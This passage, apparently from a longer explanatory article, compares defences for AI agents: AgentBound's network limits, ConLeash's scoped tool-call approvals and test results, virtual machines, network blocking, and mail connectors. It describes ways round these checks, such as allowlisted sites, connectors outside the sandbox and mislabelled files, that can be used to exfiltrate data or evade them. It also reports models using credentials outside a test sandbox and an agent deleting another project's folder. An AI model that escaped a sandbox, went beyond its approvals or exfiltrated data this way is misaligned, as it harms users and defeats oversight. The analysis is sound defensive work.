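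The design's network limits have two smaller gaps. The sandbox installs the server's package before it turns on the network rules, so a setup script in a malicious package could run while the network is still open. The rules also identify sites by IP address instead of domain name. Websites that use the same hosting company often share an address, so a rule meant to allow one site may also allow others.

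The sandbox adds little delay. On a Mac, it added about 90 to 320 milliseconds to a server's start and an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation. Choosing folders and addresses is a larger burden, and the user may have to repeat it whenever a task needs a different folder. AgentBound also covers only MCP servers. If the agent can do the same thing through a shell or the screen, the user needs a limit there too. Zhu and Wang's cross-interface method addresses this problem.

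### Fewer and better-scoped questions

AgentBound sets limits when a server starts. ConLeash, the system Li and colleagues proposed in May 2026, instead checks each tool call and tries to ask the user only when a call goes beyond something they have already approved. It describes every call with four properties:

φ = (where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, what the call does)

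A call goes ahead without a prompt if φ ⊑ φ′, where φ′ is an earlier approval. The symbol means that the call is no broader than the approval in any of the four properties. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in a sales folder and use them in the conversation:

- Reading another price list in that folder needs no prompt.
- Searching the whole home folder needs one, because the data comes from a wider area.
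- Deleting a price list needs one, because the call does more than read.
- Emailing a price list needs one, because the data goes somewhere else.

The prompt offers approvals of different scope, such as one file, one folder or everything under a project. Users can also write rules in plain English that override any approval, for instance that no file from outside the project may go to an outsider. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through later steps, so compressing a private file into an archive doesn't remove its label.

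Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, most of which included an attempt to exceed an approval or break a rule. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped or questioned. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the right answers from their own definition of consent. ConLeash did worst on the absolute rules, getting at least one step wrong in 22 of the 141 sequences that tested them. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events because its rule language can't distinguish a company's own email addresses from others.

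The second test used 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. The researchers counted 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved, and compared three ways of catching them:

| Method | Calls caught, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always Allow" for a tool or server | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges the risk of each call | 6 (2.1%) |
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |

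The zero is unsurprising, given how "Always Allow" works. The auto mode figure isn't a safety failure rate, because auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while this test counted any step outside an approved boundary. Most of those steps may have been harmless. In one case that may have been harmful, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. The comparison also doesn't show how often ConLeash would have interrupted the developers unnecessarily.

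Sixteen people then tried ConLeash on short tasks. Before the study, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. They gave lasting approvals in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts and 46.3% with ConLeash, but each ConLeash approval had a boundary. ConLeash handled 41.9% of tool calls without asking because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

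These results are promising, given that other prompts are less effective because people approve most of what an agent requests. But the 16 volunteers in this short study were probably paying more attention than they would after months of daily use. The study also measured what people chose and preferred, not whether they avoided harm.

ConLeash's decisions follow fixed rules, but it uses a language model to work out the four properties of each call. If the model labels a confidential file as ordinary, ConLeash will apply its rules to the wrong description and the user may never see a prompt. The model also adds 4.69 seconds per call, which the paper's abstract leaves out of its overhead figure of 8.2 milliseconds per step. A task with 100 calls would take almost eight minutes longer unless ConLeash could reuse earlier descriptions. ConLeash also assumes that servers are honest, so it wouldn't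 have caught postmark-mcp either.

### What a virtual machine achieves

A virtual machine limits what an agent can reach because the agent's commands act on a simulated disk instead of the user's own. If the user shares one folder with the virtual machine, as people did with Cowork's local version, the agent's commands can't open the rest of the home folder.

Running an agent in a virtual machine protects well against accidents. If the agent erases the drive, it destroys only a simulated drive, which the user can restore from a saved copy. It also can't add a command to the user's own `.zshrc` file or find an SSH key that isn't stored in the virtual machine. Unlike a permission prompt, a virtual machine doesn't depend on the user making a good decision each time.

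A sandbox doesn't protect a shared folder, where the agent can usually overwrite and delete files as freely as it could without the sandbox. It also doesn't protect accounts the user signs in to from inside the sandbox, because those are on someone else's servers.

Sandboxes can also fail because of a software flaw or incorrect settings. Containers such as AgentBound's share the operating system's kernel with other programs, so a flaw in the kernel can let software escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest models still occasionally used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox, though far less often than an earlier model had.

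How much a virtual machine limits an agent's usefulness depends on the task. Writing code or converting documents works well in one, apart from the memory and disk space it uses. An agent that should tidy the user's photo library or operate a program on the desktop can't do so until the user brings the photos or the program into the virtual machine, and each addition gives the agent more to reach.

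### What blocking the network achieves

In the SSH key test, the server read the key but could not send it anywhere, so blocking the network helps even when limits on files fail. If every exit channel is blocked, the number of routes counted earlier falls to zero. But the agent can still damage files, and any text it reads still goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the user's own computer.

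Many tasks need the network, however, such as installing a package, looking up a price or publishing a website. A common compromise is to block everything by default and allow a short list of sites. That works only if the agent can't send data to a stranger through those sites. If the list includes GitHub, for example, an agent might be able to upload a private file to an attacker's GitHub account, because the connection would go to an approved address.

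### How an approved connector carries data out

A connector can bypass a network block because its traffic often doesn't pass through the sandbox. The agent's shell may run in a virtual machine with no network access, but when the model calls a mail tool, the harness passes that call to a server outside the machine. Cowork's network setting, for instance, doesn't cover MCP servers.

Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine that shares only a folder of contracts. The table shows what could happen if it followed a malicious instruction:

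| Harm | Open network | No network | No network, plus a mail connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing an SSH key from the home folder | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deleting a contract | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Sending a contract to a stranger | Possible | Blocked | Possible, by email |

The mail connector doesn't break any rule in the last column. The user approved it for sending mail, the mail service receives a valid token, and the contract is an ordinary attachment. Li and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which an agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and emails it with a tool the user has already approved.

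Removing the ability to send restores the protection shown in the second column. The agent can still write drafts for the user to send. If the agent has to send mail itself, its user or company can restrict the recipients. An agent that reports only to an accountant needs one permitted address, and a mail gateway can enforce this regardless of what the model has read. A malicious instruction could still make the agent send the accountant the wrong contract, but the gateway would block it from going to a stranger.

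A fixed list of recipients is less practical for an agent that answers new customers, since anyone might write to it. The company can instead restrict what the agent reads, for example by giving it the product manuals and the customer's message but no contracts.
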